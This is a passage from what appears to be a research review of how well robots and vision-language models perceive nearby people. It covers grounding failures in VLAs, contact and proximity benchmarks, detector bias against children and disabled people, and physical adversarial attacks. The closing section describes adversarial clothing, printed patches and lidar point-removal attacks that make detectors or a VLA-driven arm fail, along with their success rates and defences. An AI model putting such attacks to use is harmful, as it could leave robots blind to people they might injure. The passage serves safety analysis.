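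Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found a similar gap by asking four models for a different object in a familiar scene. In 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of simulated trials, the arm went for the object it had learned to pick up in that scene. Probes on two of the models identified the requested object almost perfectly. They say they have not established what causes the failure.

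### Grounding and a shortcut in the same model

In November 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues found a likely cause of one such failure in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. They swapped the positions of two objects in a simulation and had six VLAs reach for one of them. Five almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did this too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. Its attention from the object's name to the image had also shifted to the new position, so the model seemed to have located the object.

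In π0.5, the instruction can affect the movement through two pathways. In the grounding pathway, the object's name influences how the model processes the image, and the part that generates movement then uses the processed image. In the direct pathway, the instruction reaches that part without going through the image. Zhang and colleagues blocked one pathway at a time and used a stricter count of reaches, which excluded any that a habit from another task could explain.

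| Condition | Reaches to the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Both pathways intact | 29 |
| Grounding pathway blocked | 0 |
| Direct pathway blocked | 64 |

The grounding pathway was therefore already guiding the arm, but the direct pathway often overrode it and pulled the arm towards the old position. When the objects were in their usual places, π0.5 reached the right one in 199 of 200 episodes even with the direct pathway blocked. The conflict is hidden in a familiar scene because both pathways guide the arm to the same place.

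The related model π0 also went to the old position, but its attention did not follow the object, and blocking either pathway produced no reaches to the object. The two models therefore fail in a similar way for different reasons. SALSA's results could also have different explanations. Information about people in OmniVLA might have no effect on the path, or it might have a small effect that visual contrast overrides. Finding out would require similar interventions on OmniVLA. *VLA-Trace* (2026) takes a similar approach, blocking attention between parts of a model to test whether information present in the model affects its movement.

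Zhang and colleagues turned their finding into a correction that needs no retraining. π0.5 generates a movement by starting with random numbers and adjusting them in several steps. The correction changes each adjustment v to

v + 5 · v_g − v_d

where v_g is the grounding pathway's contribution and v_d is that of the direct pathway. In one set of tests with moved objects, the share of episodes in which the arm reached the right object rose from 22 to 53 per cent, and task success rose from 17 to 41 per cent. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7 to 95.2 per cent. The researchers chose the factor of 5 using some of the starting positions that were also in the final test, so the gains may be a little too high.

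The correction did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, because the model's attention didn't single out the bottle and so left no useful signal to strengthen.

It is unclear how well this would work on a mobile robot. The extra calculations would slow its reactions. The correction also strengthens the link between the image and the things the instruction names. If the instruction were to go to the lift, that would be the lift, not the person standing in front of it.

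## How well do current models judge where people are and whether contact is near?

A navigation model can detect a person and still plan a path as if nobody were there, so its path is weak evidence of what it can perceive. Researchers can also question a vision-language model directly. In three studies from 2025 and 2026, they asked models where people were, whether a robot was touching someone or about to, and how unsafe the robot's situation was.

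### Questions about numbered pedestrians

Munje and colleagues built SocialNav-SUB, a benchmark of 4,968 multiple-choice questions about 60 scenes from SCAND. They chose scenes with large crowds, people close to the robot, and sideways movement by the robot. Each scene is a 2.5-second sequence of ten images, with an average of 6.65 people labeled with numbers. The questions include whether Person 2 is ahead of the robot, behind it, to its left or to its right, whether she ends up closer to it, and whether she is in its way as it heads to its goal.

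Many of these questions have no single right answer, since someone diagonally in front of the robot is both ahead of it and to one side. The researchers therefore put the questions for each scene to at least five people and scored the models by agreement:

agreement = average over all questions of (respondents who gave the same answer / respondents asked)

Suppose three of five respondents place Person 2 to the left of the robot and two place her ahead of it. The answer "left" then scores 0.6, "ahead" scores 0.4 and "behind" scores 0. No answer can score more than 0.6 on this question, so a program gets the highest possible average by always picking the most common human answer.

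| | All questions | Positions | Movement over time | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Simple rules | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Average single human | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
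| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

The best model, o4-mini, scored well below the ceiling of 0.74, but it agreed with the respondents slightly more often than they agreed with one another. The respondents were members of the public answering online, and some may have been careless.

The comparison with the rules matters more to someone building a robot. The program decides whether a person is in the way by drawing a line from the robot to its goal and checking whether the person's path crosses it. If it does, the program's answer is that the robot will avoid the person. The program uses the positions estimated by the tracking software, while the models had to read those positions off the annotated pictures. On these questions, a robot that already has a tracker would have gained nothing by using any of the five models.

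The people were already numbered, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can find them. A model can also do well on some questions without knowing where people are. LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored 0.05 on people's starting positions, far worse than guessing. Yet it scored 0.80 on whether someone ended up in the robot's way, about the same as o4-mini and the rules. Most of the numbered people were probably not in the way, so a model could score well by usually answering "no".

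### Crowds and blind corners

Munje and colleagues write that the models failed especially often in dense crowds, but they support this mostly with selected examples. In one, the models failed to recognise that a numbered person was on the left. The only count they give is for Gemini 2.0, and the scenes in which it failed had only slightly more people on average (12.26) than the others (11.91).

For blind corners they give failure rates, counting an answer as a failure if not one respondent had chosen it.

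| Model | All scenes | Blind corners |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.4% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 15.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 26.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 33.8% | 33.3% |

Four of the five models did slightly worse at blind corners, but only o4-mini's difference is close to statistically significant. The published error margins imply that most of the models were asked about 225 blind-corner questions. An average scene has 83 questions, so these rates may come from as few as three scenes. The benchmark also leaves out the most dangerous moment at a blind corner, before a person appears, because its questions identify people by number and a person who hasn't appeared yet doesn't have one.

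### Better positions lead to better choices

The researchers also gave Gemini 2.0 the most common human answers to the questions about position and movement before asking it about interaction. Its agreement on whether a person affected the robot's movement rose from 0.64 to 0.78. Part of this gain is trivial, since knowing that someone is in the way nearly determines whether they affect the robot. The researchers reported smaller gains after correcting for this.

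They also marked several possible next positions on the image and asked each model to choose one. Without any description of the scene, o4-mini chose the position the human driver had taken in 36 per cent of cases. This rose to 39 per cent when the prompt included the model's own answers about the people, and to 46 per cent when it included human answers. With random answers, it fell to 31 per cent. Wrong information about people can evidently lead to worse choices of movement than no information, at least when the model receives it as text.

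### Is the robot touching someone?

SocialNav-SUB has no questions about contact. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) introduces TouchSafeBench, a benchmark almost entirely about contact. It has 2,940 simulated episodes in which Spot, a four-legged robot about a metre long, shares a home with a walking person. The simulator registers every contact between the robot's body and the person, the walls or the furniture, so the labels don't depend on anyone's judgement.

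Each of the two tasks uses 450 three-image clips. In the recognition task, the model must decide whether the robot is moving safely, touching its surroundings or touching the person. In the warning task, it must decide whether the robot is about to collide with its surroundings, with the person or with neither. Each of the three answers is correct for 150 clips per task, so random guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 33 per cent.

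The models tested were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model with extra training in spatial reasoning for robots. The two-camera set-up has one camera on the robot's arm and one on the person's head. The four-camera set-up adds two outside views. The map shows both paths from above. This table gives the results with ordinary colour images. A false alarm is a warning of either kind of collision when the event was a near miss.

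| Who answered | Input | Macro-F1, recognition | Macro-F1, warning | False alarms on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Two cameras | 50.9% | 41.1% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | Four cameras | 56.2% | 47.5% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | Map | 37.3% | 50.7% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Two cameras | 46.8% | 48.0% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Four cameras | 51.2% | 48.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Map | 39.2% | 49.9% | 28% |
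| Robotics-ER 1.6 | Two cameras | 49.6% | 42.3% | 34% |
| Robotics-ER 1.6 | Four cameras | 46.3% | 40.8% | 34% |
| Robotics-ER 1.6 | Map | 24.2% | 39.6% | 6% |
| Human expert | Two cameras | 58.3% | 59.9% | 47% |
| Human expert | Four cameras | 74.1% | 75.3% | 22% |

With four cameras, the best model scored 56 per cent on recognition and the human expert scored 74 per cent. The expert scored only 58 per cent with two cameras, so the camera angles account for much of what looks like model failure. Only one expert was tested, and that person did the two-camera and four-camera clips in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

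Even the two-camera results are probably better than a robot would achieve on a pavement, because passers-by don't wear cameras that send it pictures. The study didn't test the robot's camera alone.

Across the different kinds of image, the models recognised an average of 39 per cent of the collisions with a person, ranging from 15 to 63 per cent. The average includes some unhelpful inputs, such as depth images without colour. Each clip also spans less than a tenth of a second, showing only the moment of contact and the two images just before it. This leaves little movement to see, although the expert did much better on the same kind of clip.

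For collisions with walls and furniture, the average was only 21 per cent. The expert, working from two cameras, also found these collisions the hardest to judge, because neither camera shows the whole robot and a light touch leaves no visible trace.

### Why depth images did not reliably help

Depth images, which store a distance at every pixel, did not reliably improve the models' scores. When GPT-5.5 received depth images instead of colour ones, its macro-F1 for recognition fell from 50.9 to 38.3 per cent. With both, it was 51.4 per cent. In the warning task, depth images drawn in false colours raised GPT-5.5 from 41.1 to 46.3 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 48.0 to 51.2 per cent, but lowered the robotics model from 42.3 to 38.0 per cent. Each score has a margin of error of about five points, so most of these changes could be chance, but GPT-5.5's drop on depth alone is too large for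 that.

In these depth images, brightness values from 0 to 255 represent distances from 0 to 10 metres. A pixel with the value 20 marks a surface 20 / 255 × 10 = 0.78 metres from the camera. To judge contact, the model also has to work out where that surface is relative to the robot's body. Spot's arm camera sits on the gripper at the front, with most of the body behind it. If a back leg is pressed against a door frame, no pixel in the arm camera's image records the distance between the leg and the frame.

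Wang, Xu and Huang argue that depth didn't help because this link to the body was missing. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for instance by drawing the robot's outline into the images. Unlike Munje and colleagues, they also didn't compare the models with a simple geometric program, so their results can't show whether the depth images contained enough information for a better method to use.

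### Losing track of the robot's own body

The models' written explanations show the problem more directly. In one clip, a wall fills the arm camera's view during a collision, but the model discounts this because the robot's body is behind the camera, although the prompt had stated that the gripper and arm are part of the body. In another, the model describes a wall or doorway right next to the robot but reports no collision because it finds no visible overlap or bending, which the cameras could hardly show.

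The models make the opposite error with people. They may report a collision or warn of one when a person looks very large in the gripper camera but is standing still beside the robot's path. Also, when the robot was about to hit a wall or furniture, about half of the models' wrong answers named the person as the one at risk. A robot that acted on such an answer might swerve away from someone it was not going to touch.

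Apart from that last figure, the paper gives examples of these errors but no counts. A written explanation, like a written box, may not reflect what produced the answer.

### False alarms when someone is merely close

In the near-miss clips, the person is less than 1.5 metres from the robot but no contact follows, so these clips test whether a model can distinguish closeness from danger. With two cameras, GPT-5.5 gave a false warning in 77 per cent of them. The robotics model did so in 34 per cent, but its macro-F1 for warnings was hardly better because it also missed more of the real collisions with people.

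Some of these alarms were more reasonable than the score suggests. The 1.5 metres is measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the person. If Spot faces someone at that distance, half of its length and half of the person's width take up about 0.75 metres, leaving a gap of about 0.75 metres. That is within Hall's personal zone, where many designers would want a robot to slow down. But the models had to answer a narrower question, and a warning that sounds whenever a person is near adds little to what a distance sensor already provides.

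The overhead map sharply reduced false alarms, to between 6 and 34 per cent, presumably because it shows where both paths lead, but it made the models worse at recognising contact. A monitor that has to avoid false alarms and recognise contact would need both the map and the cameras, and the robot would have to produce the map itself by tracking people.

The clips before a collision with a person end at most 0.67 seconds before contact, and the robot in the earlier stopping calculation needs two seconds to stop. Even a correct warning at the end of a clip could therefore only soften the impact.

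### The same errors on real recordings

To check whether the simulation was to blame, the researchers tested GPT-5.5 on THÖR-MAGNI, a set of recordings in which a wheeled robot moves among walking people. Motion capture measured the true distances. Nobody in the recordings touches the robot, so the researchers asked the model whether anyone was within a metre of the robot or soon would be.

GPT-5.5 was right in 52 per cent of 50 clips about the present, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and in 66 per cent of 50 clips about the near future. Twelve of the clips about the present came close without crossing the limit, and the model reported a near-collision in 10 of them.

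The model also had to write down its distance estimates before its answer, and the answer agreed with them in 49 of the 50 clips about the present. The estimates correlated only weakly with the true distances (0.24). GPT-5.5 estimated a distance of less than one metre in 6 of the 20 images where the person was more than two metres from the robot. The researchers conclude that the failure was in perception rather than in the decision. The agreement between estimates and answers fits that conclusion, though the model could also have written distances to suit an overall impression of danger.

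Predicting was easier than judging the present because the images for prediction were half a second apart, instead of a tenth, so they showed the gap closing. A robot that sends images to a VLM should therefore probably space them out. However, the test was small, and its camera was on a person's head, not the robot. When the robot was far away and often out of view, the model still predicted a near-collision in 8 of 13 clips.

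### High accuracy without recognising an unsafe frame

Clips with equal numbers of safe and dangerous moments are useful for testing, but a real robot is rarely about to hit anyone. Farooq and colleagues used continuous recordings, which reflect this. Their 34,912 frames come from 25 recordings of three robots: an indoor robot among pedestrians, a TIAGo robot made by PAL Robotics, and a robot in outdoor crowds. They tested three open models with seven to eight billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, without extra training. Each model received between 2 and 32 recent images, either alone or with the robot's speed and lidar distances as text. This gave 96 settings.

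With 32 images and no other data, Qwen had an accuracy of 73.19 per cent. Broken down by class, the result looks very different.

| True label | Frames | Share | Recall | Correct frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 24,996 | 71.6% | 91.71% | about 22,924 |
| Potentially unsafe | 8,497 | 24.3% | 30.94% | about 2,629 |
| Unsafe | 1,419 | 4.1% | 0% | 0 |

Qwen did not label a single unsafe frame correctly. This lowered its accuracy by at most 4.1 points, because only 4.1 per cent of the frames were unsafe. A program that always answered "safe" would be right on 71.6 per cent of frames, only 1.6 points less than Qwen.

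Macro-F1 makes the weakness more visible, at 41 per cent for Qwen and 28 per cent for the program that always answers "safe". But it does not show that recall for the unsafe class is zero. The highest unsafe recall in any of the 96 settings was 1.06 per cent, or about 15 of the 1,419 unsafe frames.

This doesn't mean that the models overlooked 99 per cent of the people in danger, because about two thirds of the unsafe frames may have nothing to do with people. Those 962 frames come from the PAL robot, whose labels depend on the distance to any obstacle in front of it. The prompt also described "unsafe" as contact, extreme closeness or an unavoidable collision, but didn't give the distance limits used for the labels. Someone 0.55 metres from the indoor robot is labelled unsafe, but "potentially unsafe" would be a reasonable answer to that prompt.

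The results with lidar data suggest that poor visual perception doesn't fully explain the models' errors. In these settings, the prompt included the distance to obstacles and an estimate of the robot's stopping distance or time, yet the models still almost never correctly chose "unsafe", the strongest label. Qwen's recall for potentially unsafe frames rose from 31 to 50 per cent with 32 images, but its recall for unsafe frames stayed near zero.

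### Warnings before the event

Farooq and colleagues argue that a monitor should recognise danger before it becomes acute, and that a "potentially unsafe" answer can serve as the warning. They checked whether such an answer came before each of 86 unsafe events. They counted a warning as actionable if it left enough time to react and brake, with a safety margin, but came no more than a set number of seconds earlier than needed. The table uses their longest limit, five seconds.

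| Model and input | Actionable | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 images | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 images | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| InternVL, 30 images and sensor data | 17 | 51 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen, 6 images and sensor data | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |
| Qwen, 32 images and sensor data | 14 | 42 | 10 | 20 |

InternVL gave some warning before up to 84 of the 86 events, although it almost never used the label "unsafe" correctly. The researchers conclude that general-purpose vision-language models can support early safety monitoring. They suggest that blur and blocked views may make the final moment hard to classify, even when the model detected the growing risk in earlier images.

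Counting only actionable warnings may be too strict a measure of what a robot needs. A robot that slows down eight seconds before a close encounter and stays slow until it is over loses a little time but protects the person. An early warning does no harm if the model keeps repeating it.

But a program that always answered "potentially unsafe" would also warn before almost every event. The paper doesn't count the warnings that no unsafe event followed, but its accuracy figures imply a minimum number of false alarms on single frames. With six images, InternVL was right on 54.29 per cent of frames, so it was wrong on about 15,958. Only 9,916 frames were unsafe or potentially unsafe. Even if it got all of those wrong, at least 6,042 of its errors were on safe frames, or 24 per cent of all safe frames. The true share must be higher if it got any of the unsafe or potentially unsafe frames right.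 A robot that slowed down for every false alarm would be slow for much of its working day.

With two images, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 8 per cent, and this setting also had the most actionable warnings. This is the most promising result in the study, but the setting beat the next-best one by only one event, which is too small a difference to recommend it over the others. All of the tests also ran on recordings, so no robot slowed down in response to a warning.

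A robot could also ignore warnings that the model gives with low confidence. This might work with Qwen, which was consistently more confident when it was right. With 26 or more images and no sensor data, InternVL was clearly more confident when it was wrong, so this filter would be more likely to discard its correct warnings than its false ones.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro warned far too often in TouchSafeBench, while the models in Farooq and colleagues' study almost never reported that a situation was unsafe. The wording of the question probably explains part of this difference, because the models in both studies reported possible danger much more readily than present danger. In TouchSafeBench, the models correctly labelled 79 per cent of near misses as safe when they had to judge the present, but only 44 per cent when they had to predict a collision.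 They recognised 39 per cent of actual collisions with people and 57 per cent of those about to happen. In Farooq and colleagues' study, InternVL often answered "potentially unsafe" and hardly ever "unsafe".

A model's recall on one of these tests therefore can't predict how well it will answer a different question when used on a robot. The tests also differ in their inputs and in what counts as a correct answer.

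| | SocialNav-SUB | TouchSafeBench | Farooq and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Real, people numbered | Simulated, no marks | Real, no marks |
| Length of clip | 10 images | 3 images | 2 to 32 images |
| Correct answer comes from | Human respondents | Contacts in the simulator | Measured distances and bumper contact |
| Share of dangerous cases | Not applicable | Two thirds | 4% unsafe, 24% potentially unsafe |
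| What a good score could hide | That the model can't find people by itself | That it needs cameras the robot lacks | That it misses every unsafe frame |

In their study of four danger levels, Rudas and Kuzmenko required a model to mark the person who makes the scene dangerous. None of the main scores requires this, so a model could improve on all three tests and still have weak visual grounding.

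### What newer models have changed

Newer models have since replaced most of those in these studies. SocialNav-SUB tested models from 2024 and 2025, so its finding that simple rules beat every model may well not hold for current ones.

Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a successor to Robotics-ER 1.6, on 30 July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new model outperforms ER 1.6 and other leading models on Human Proximity, a benchmark of how well a model detects people nearby. The new model also stopped a humanoid robot when a person was near and let it continue only once the area was clear. ER 1.6's results are therefore out of date as a measure of how well Google's robotics models detect people.

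Stopping whenever a person is near is a sensible rule for a humanoid at a workbench, but following it doesn't show that ER 2 is better at judging contact. The rule doesn't require the model to distinguish a near miss from a collision, and many such stops would count as false alarms on TouchSafeBench.

Slow answers are also less of a problem with ER 2. Hansen and Xu describe response times below one second, compared with about three seconds for GPT-4V in VLM-Social-Nav.

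ER 2 is less precise at timing events. When it had to find the moment in a video when something important happened, such as a cup being full enough to stop pouring, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. This is longer than the 0.67 seconds TouchSafeBench allows before contact with a person, although the videos are too different for a direct comparison.

In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including in transport and wherever a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

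## Which people and conditions are most often missed?

A detector's recall is an average over everyone in the test images, and most of those people are adults standing or walking. If the detector often misses a type of person who rarely appears in the images, the average barely changes. In this invented example, two versions of a detector process images of 1,000 people, 40 of them children.

| | Adults missed (of 960) | Children missed (of 40) | Overall recall |
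|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 48 (5%) | 16 (40%) | 93.6% |
| New version | 24 (2.5%) | 24 (60%) | 95.2% |

The new version has better average recall, so a company that compared only the averages would install it, even though it misses more than half of the children.

### Children

The most detailed measurements come from research on self-driving cars. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of street images. On average, the detectors missed 43.9 per cent of the children and 23.8 per cent of the adults. Only 591 of the 20,115 people labelled by age were children, so the overall miss rate works out at 24.3 per cent, barely higher than for adults alone.

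| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 3.4 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 1.4 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 1.3 |

Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest adults of all eight detectors, but it missed children five times as often as adults. So a better detector can leave children with a larger share of the remaining risk. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) had already found that all 24 leading detectors of the time missed children more often than adults.

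Li and colleagues suggest that size explains much of the gap, because children take up fewer pixels than adults at the same distance. If so, a child right in front of a delivery robot may be easier to detect than you would expect from these figures. But the researchers didn't compare children with adults who looked equally tall in the image, so other causes are possible.

### Skin tone and gender

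The results for skin tone conflict. Li and colleagues' detectors missed 30.2 per cent of light-skinned people and 29.7 per cent of dark-skinned people, a difference that could easily be chance. Three of the eight detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2 to 4 percentage points. However, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found 2.8 per cent lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) cites audits in which person detectors of the kind used in social robots were more likely to miss darker-skinned people.

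Face detectors show a clearer gap than body detectors. In *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), Moussi, Ronval and colleagues trained a face detector that performed notably worse on Black people's faces. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) reports that commercial systems were about 25 per cent more likely to make an error on darker-skinned people in one dataset. Body detectors can also use a person's outline and clothes, which may be why their gap is smaller. A reception robot that looks for faces could therefore treat people less equally than a delivery robot that looks for bodies.

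Li and colleagues found that eight detectors missed men and women at almost the same rate by day. At night, the detectors missed 36.6 per cent of women and 33.2 per cent of men, and the gap was significant for six of the eight.

### Wheelchairs, walkers and canes

Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (*PMMA*, 2026) filmed people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a car park and trained seven detectors to distinguish nine categories of pedestrian. The best, YOLOX, reached a mean average precision of 49.5 per cent, a score that combines precision and recall across all nine categories.

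This score also penalises a detector that finds a person but chooses the wrong category, which is less dangerous than missing them. If a detector labels a cane user as an ordinary pedestrian, the robot still detects a person but may overestimate how quickly they can step aside. The people in the videos were graduate students acting as users, and the camera was on a four-metre pole, so the results are weak evidence of what a knee-high robot would detect.

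*DROW* (2016) describes software that finds wheelchairs and walkers in data from a robot's laser scanner. The software often mistook walkers for wheelchairs, but it located both well when it detected them. According to the paper, the depth cameras then common on robots had too narrow a view to capture a nearby wheelchair.

A robot that detects someone may still respond badly. On 12 September 2025, a delivery robot and a man on a mobility scooter collided in West Hollywood. In Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), he says the robot kept swerving into his path and then braked suddenly. The operator, Serve Robotics, told Inside Edition that the robot stopped after trying to give way. If so, the robot had detected him but yielded in a way that didn't suit someone who can't sidestep.

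### Posture and hidden legs

Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. The detectors more often missed people who were side-on to the camera or had their legs straight and close together. Someone crossing in front of a robot is side-on to it, and someone waiting at a kerb often stands with their legs together.

Hiding a joint in the lower body, such as a knee or ankle, raised the miss rate more than hiding one in the upper body or head. The size of the increase depended on the detector. At the same confidence setting, a hidden left ankle raised the miss rate by 28.7 percentage points for ALFNet and 6.4 for Cascade R-CNN.

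The comparison doesn't isolate the legs completely, since a parked car that hides someone's ankles usually hides their knees too. It still suggests robots should be cautious near counters, prams and shopping trolleys, which hide the same part of the body. Crowds cause similar problems because people hide one another.

There is less evidence about people who are sitting, kneeling or lying down. Some robots detect people by looking for legs, and could miss someone in these postures. In *Robot Perception of Static and Dynamic Objects with an Autonomous Floor Scrubber* (2020), one of a cleaning robot's detectors uses a depth camera to look for two upright shapes of similar colour less than a metre apart. Someone who has fallen doesn't fit that description. The robot's laser scanner, 12 centimetres above the floor, would probably still register their body as an obstacle, but it could pass over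 an outstretched hand.

### What a low camera sees up close

A robot's camera may see only part of a person who is very close. If the camera points straight ahead, the highest point it can see is

camera height + distance × tan(half the vertical viewing angle)

For a lens with a vertical viewing angle of 50 degrees, this gives the following ranges:

| Distance to the person | Camera at 0.3 m sees | Camera at 0.85 m sees |
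|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.07 to 0.53 m above the floor | 0.62 to 1.08 m |
| 1 m | 0 to 0.77 m | 0.38 to 1.32 m |
| 3 m | 0 to 1.70 m | 0 to 2.25 m |

At half a metre, the lower camera captures an adult's shins and knees. The higher one captures the hips and waist, and would miss a crawling toddler. A detector trained mostly on whole bodies may do badly on both images.

A wider lens captures more of the person but distorts them. *Legs Over Arms* (2026) describes a robot with a 360-degree camera mounted 0.85 metres above the ground, about half an adult's height. This position reduces the distortion of people nearby. The paper suggests that several fisheye cameras could keep legs in view better, especially near corners. Many service robots also have a laser scanner at floor level, which detects little more than feet and legs. *Cross-Modal Analysis of Human Detection for Robotics* (2021) describes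 DROW3x, software that combines several consecutive scans to recognise how human legs move. On data from an elderly care facility, it clearly outperformed several older methods.

### Darkness, weather and glare

The detectors in Li and colleagues' study missed 18.8 per cent of adults by day and 37.7 per cent at night. They missed 41.3 per cent of children by day and 63.2 per cent at night, although the night images contained only about 70 children. Cascade R-CNN's miss rate for adults rose only from 4.5 per cent by day to 6.8 per cent at night, while CSP's rose from 28.6 to 63.4 per cent. Some of the day and night images came from different datasets, so light may not explain the whole difference.

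Rain is harder to assess because only 277 of the images in that study showed it, and too few showed fog or snow to analyse. Researchers can simulate bad weather, as in DriveBench's degraded images, but simulated raindrops may not affect a camera the way real ones do. Glare can also hide people, for instance when low sun through a glass door turns everyone in front of it into a dark outline.

Good indoor light helps. *An Affordable AI-Integrated Smart Cane for Multimodal Mobility Assistance* (2026) reports that a small, cheap device detected people with a recall of 0.91 in about 120 encounters, so it missed about one person in eleven even though they were standing in controlled light. The device also sometimes missed objects when it moved quickly.

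### Reflective clothing

In January 2025, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published a test of whether reflective clothing helps cars detect pedestrians at night. Researchers drove a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester towards a dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore white, black, black with reflective strips, or black trousers with a reflective jacket (Autobody News, *Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention*).

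The cars approached at 25 miles per hour under three levels of street lighting. According to Zino's *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*, the CR-V hit the dummy in 84 per cent of runs and the CX-5 in 88 per cent. Neither slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips. The Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. In that run the dummy wore the strips, and the car still slowed by more than 80 per cent, according to CarExpert's *Reflective clothing could make you invisible to AEB systems*.

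Reflective clothing explains only part of the Honda's and Mazda's poor results. If each outfit had the same number of runs, the Honda must also have hit the dummy in about 79 per cent of the runs without strips, and the Mazda in about 84 per cent. Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) reports that earlier IIHS research found automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads.

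Newer cars did better in night-time tests by the motoring organisation AAA, avoiding 60 per cent of collisions in 2025 compared with none in 2019, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. The effect of high-visibility clothing in these tests depended heavily on the system, ranging from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

### How far results from cars apply to robots

A slow robot has more time to correct a mistake. In half a second, a car at 25 miles per hour travels 5.6 metres, while a robot at one metre per second travels half a metre. Indoor robots also work mostly in good light and often have a lidar that detects people regardless of what they wear.

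But robots come much closer to people and encounter them in postures that are rare on roads, such as a child sitting on a shop floor. The street tests also left out many difficult cases. Li and colleagues, for instance, labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible.

The reflective-clothing result may not apply to a robot without headlights, because the strips send light back towards its source. But depth cameras and lidars emit their own light, and a strong reflection can overload some of them. Warehouse workers often wear reflective vests, so testing a warehouse robot with them would be sensible.

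The order of the groups probably carries over better than the percentages, because children are small and darkness reduces contrast for any camera. Researchers could check this with *JRDB-Social* (2024), which adds labels for age, gender and race to a robot dataset. But most people in the dataset are male, and it probably includes few children because it was recorded on a university campus.

### Clothing and patches that hide a person

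People can also cause detection failures on purpose. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on shirts and trousers and filmed two people turning around in them. They counted a miss if the detector, an older model called Faster R-CNN, drew no confident box that overlapped the person with an IoU above 0.5. This table shows how often the detector missed them, with and without three of the nine defences tested.

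| Defence | Clothes designed against the undefended detector | Clothes designed with defences in mind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% |
| Training on deliberately altered images | 5% | 65% |
| Suppressing image areas with unusually dense detail | 25% | 70% |
| Finding and removing suspicious patches | 96% | 96% |

Training on altered images worked very well until the researchers adapted their attack to it. None of the nine defences brought the miss rate below 64 per cent for the second set of clothes. A defence tested only against old attacks may therefore look much stronger than it is.

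Smaller patterns can also make a detector miss a person. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test with a printed A4 sheet on a pedestrian's chest. As a car approached from four metres, a small, older detector missed the person for more than two seconds, but it detected them when the sheet was blank. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that its patches worked in offices and corridors, with the strongest effect at 1 to 1.5 metres, a range that matters for indoor robots.

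Fooling a detector doesn't always change how a vehicle moves. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a pattern carried by one pedestrian made a driving model detect stop signs that weren't there, but the car did not come to a full stop.

Researchers have also tested a defence on a physical robot arm controlled by a VLA. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), the arm picked up a toy duck in 19 of 20 trials, but in only 5 of 20 with an adversarial patch in view. The defence checks whether the arm appears in the image where its joint sensors place it. It detected the patch in all 20 trials and raised the number of successes with the patch in view to 16. This check may not work on a delivery robot, because its camera usually faces away from its own body.

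Lidar can also be attacked, though it doesn't respond to printed colours in this way. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites an attack that removed 90 per cent of an obstacle's lidar points with a 92.7 per cent success rate in software for self-driving cars.

### Signs that mislead a vision-language model

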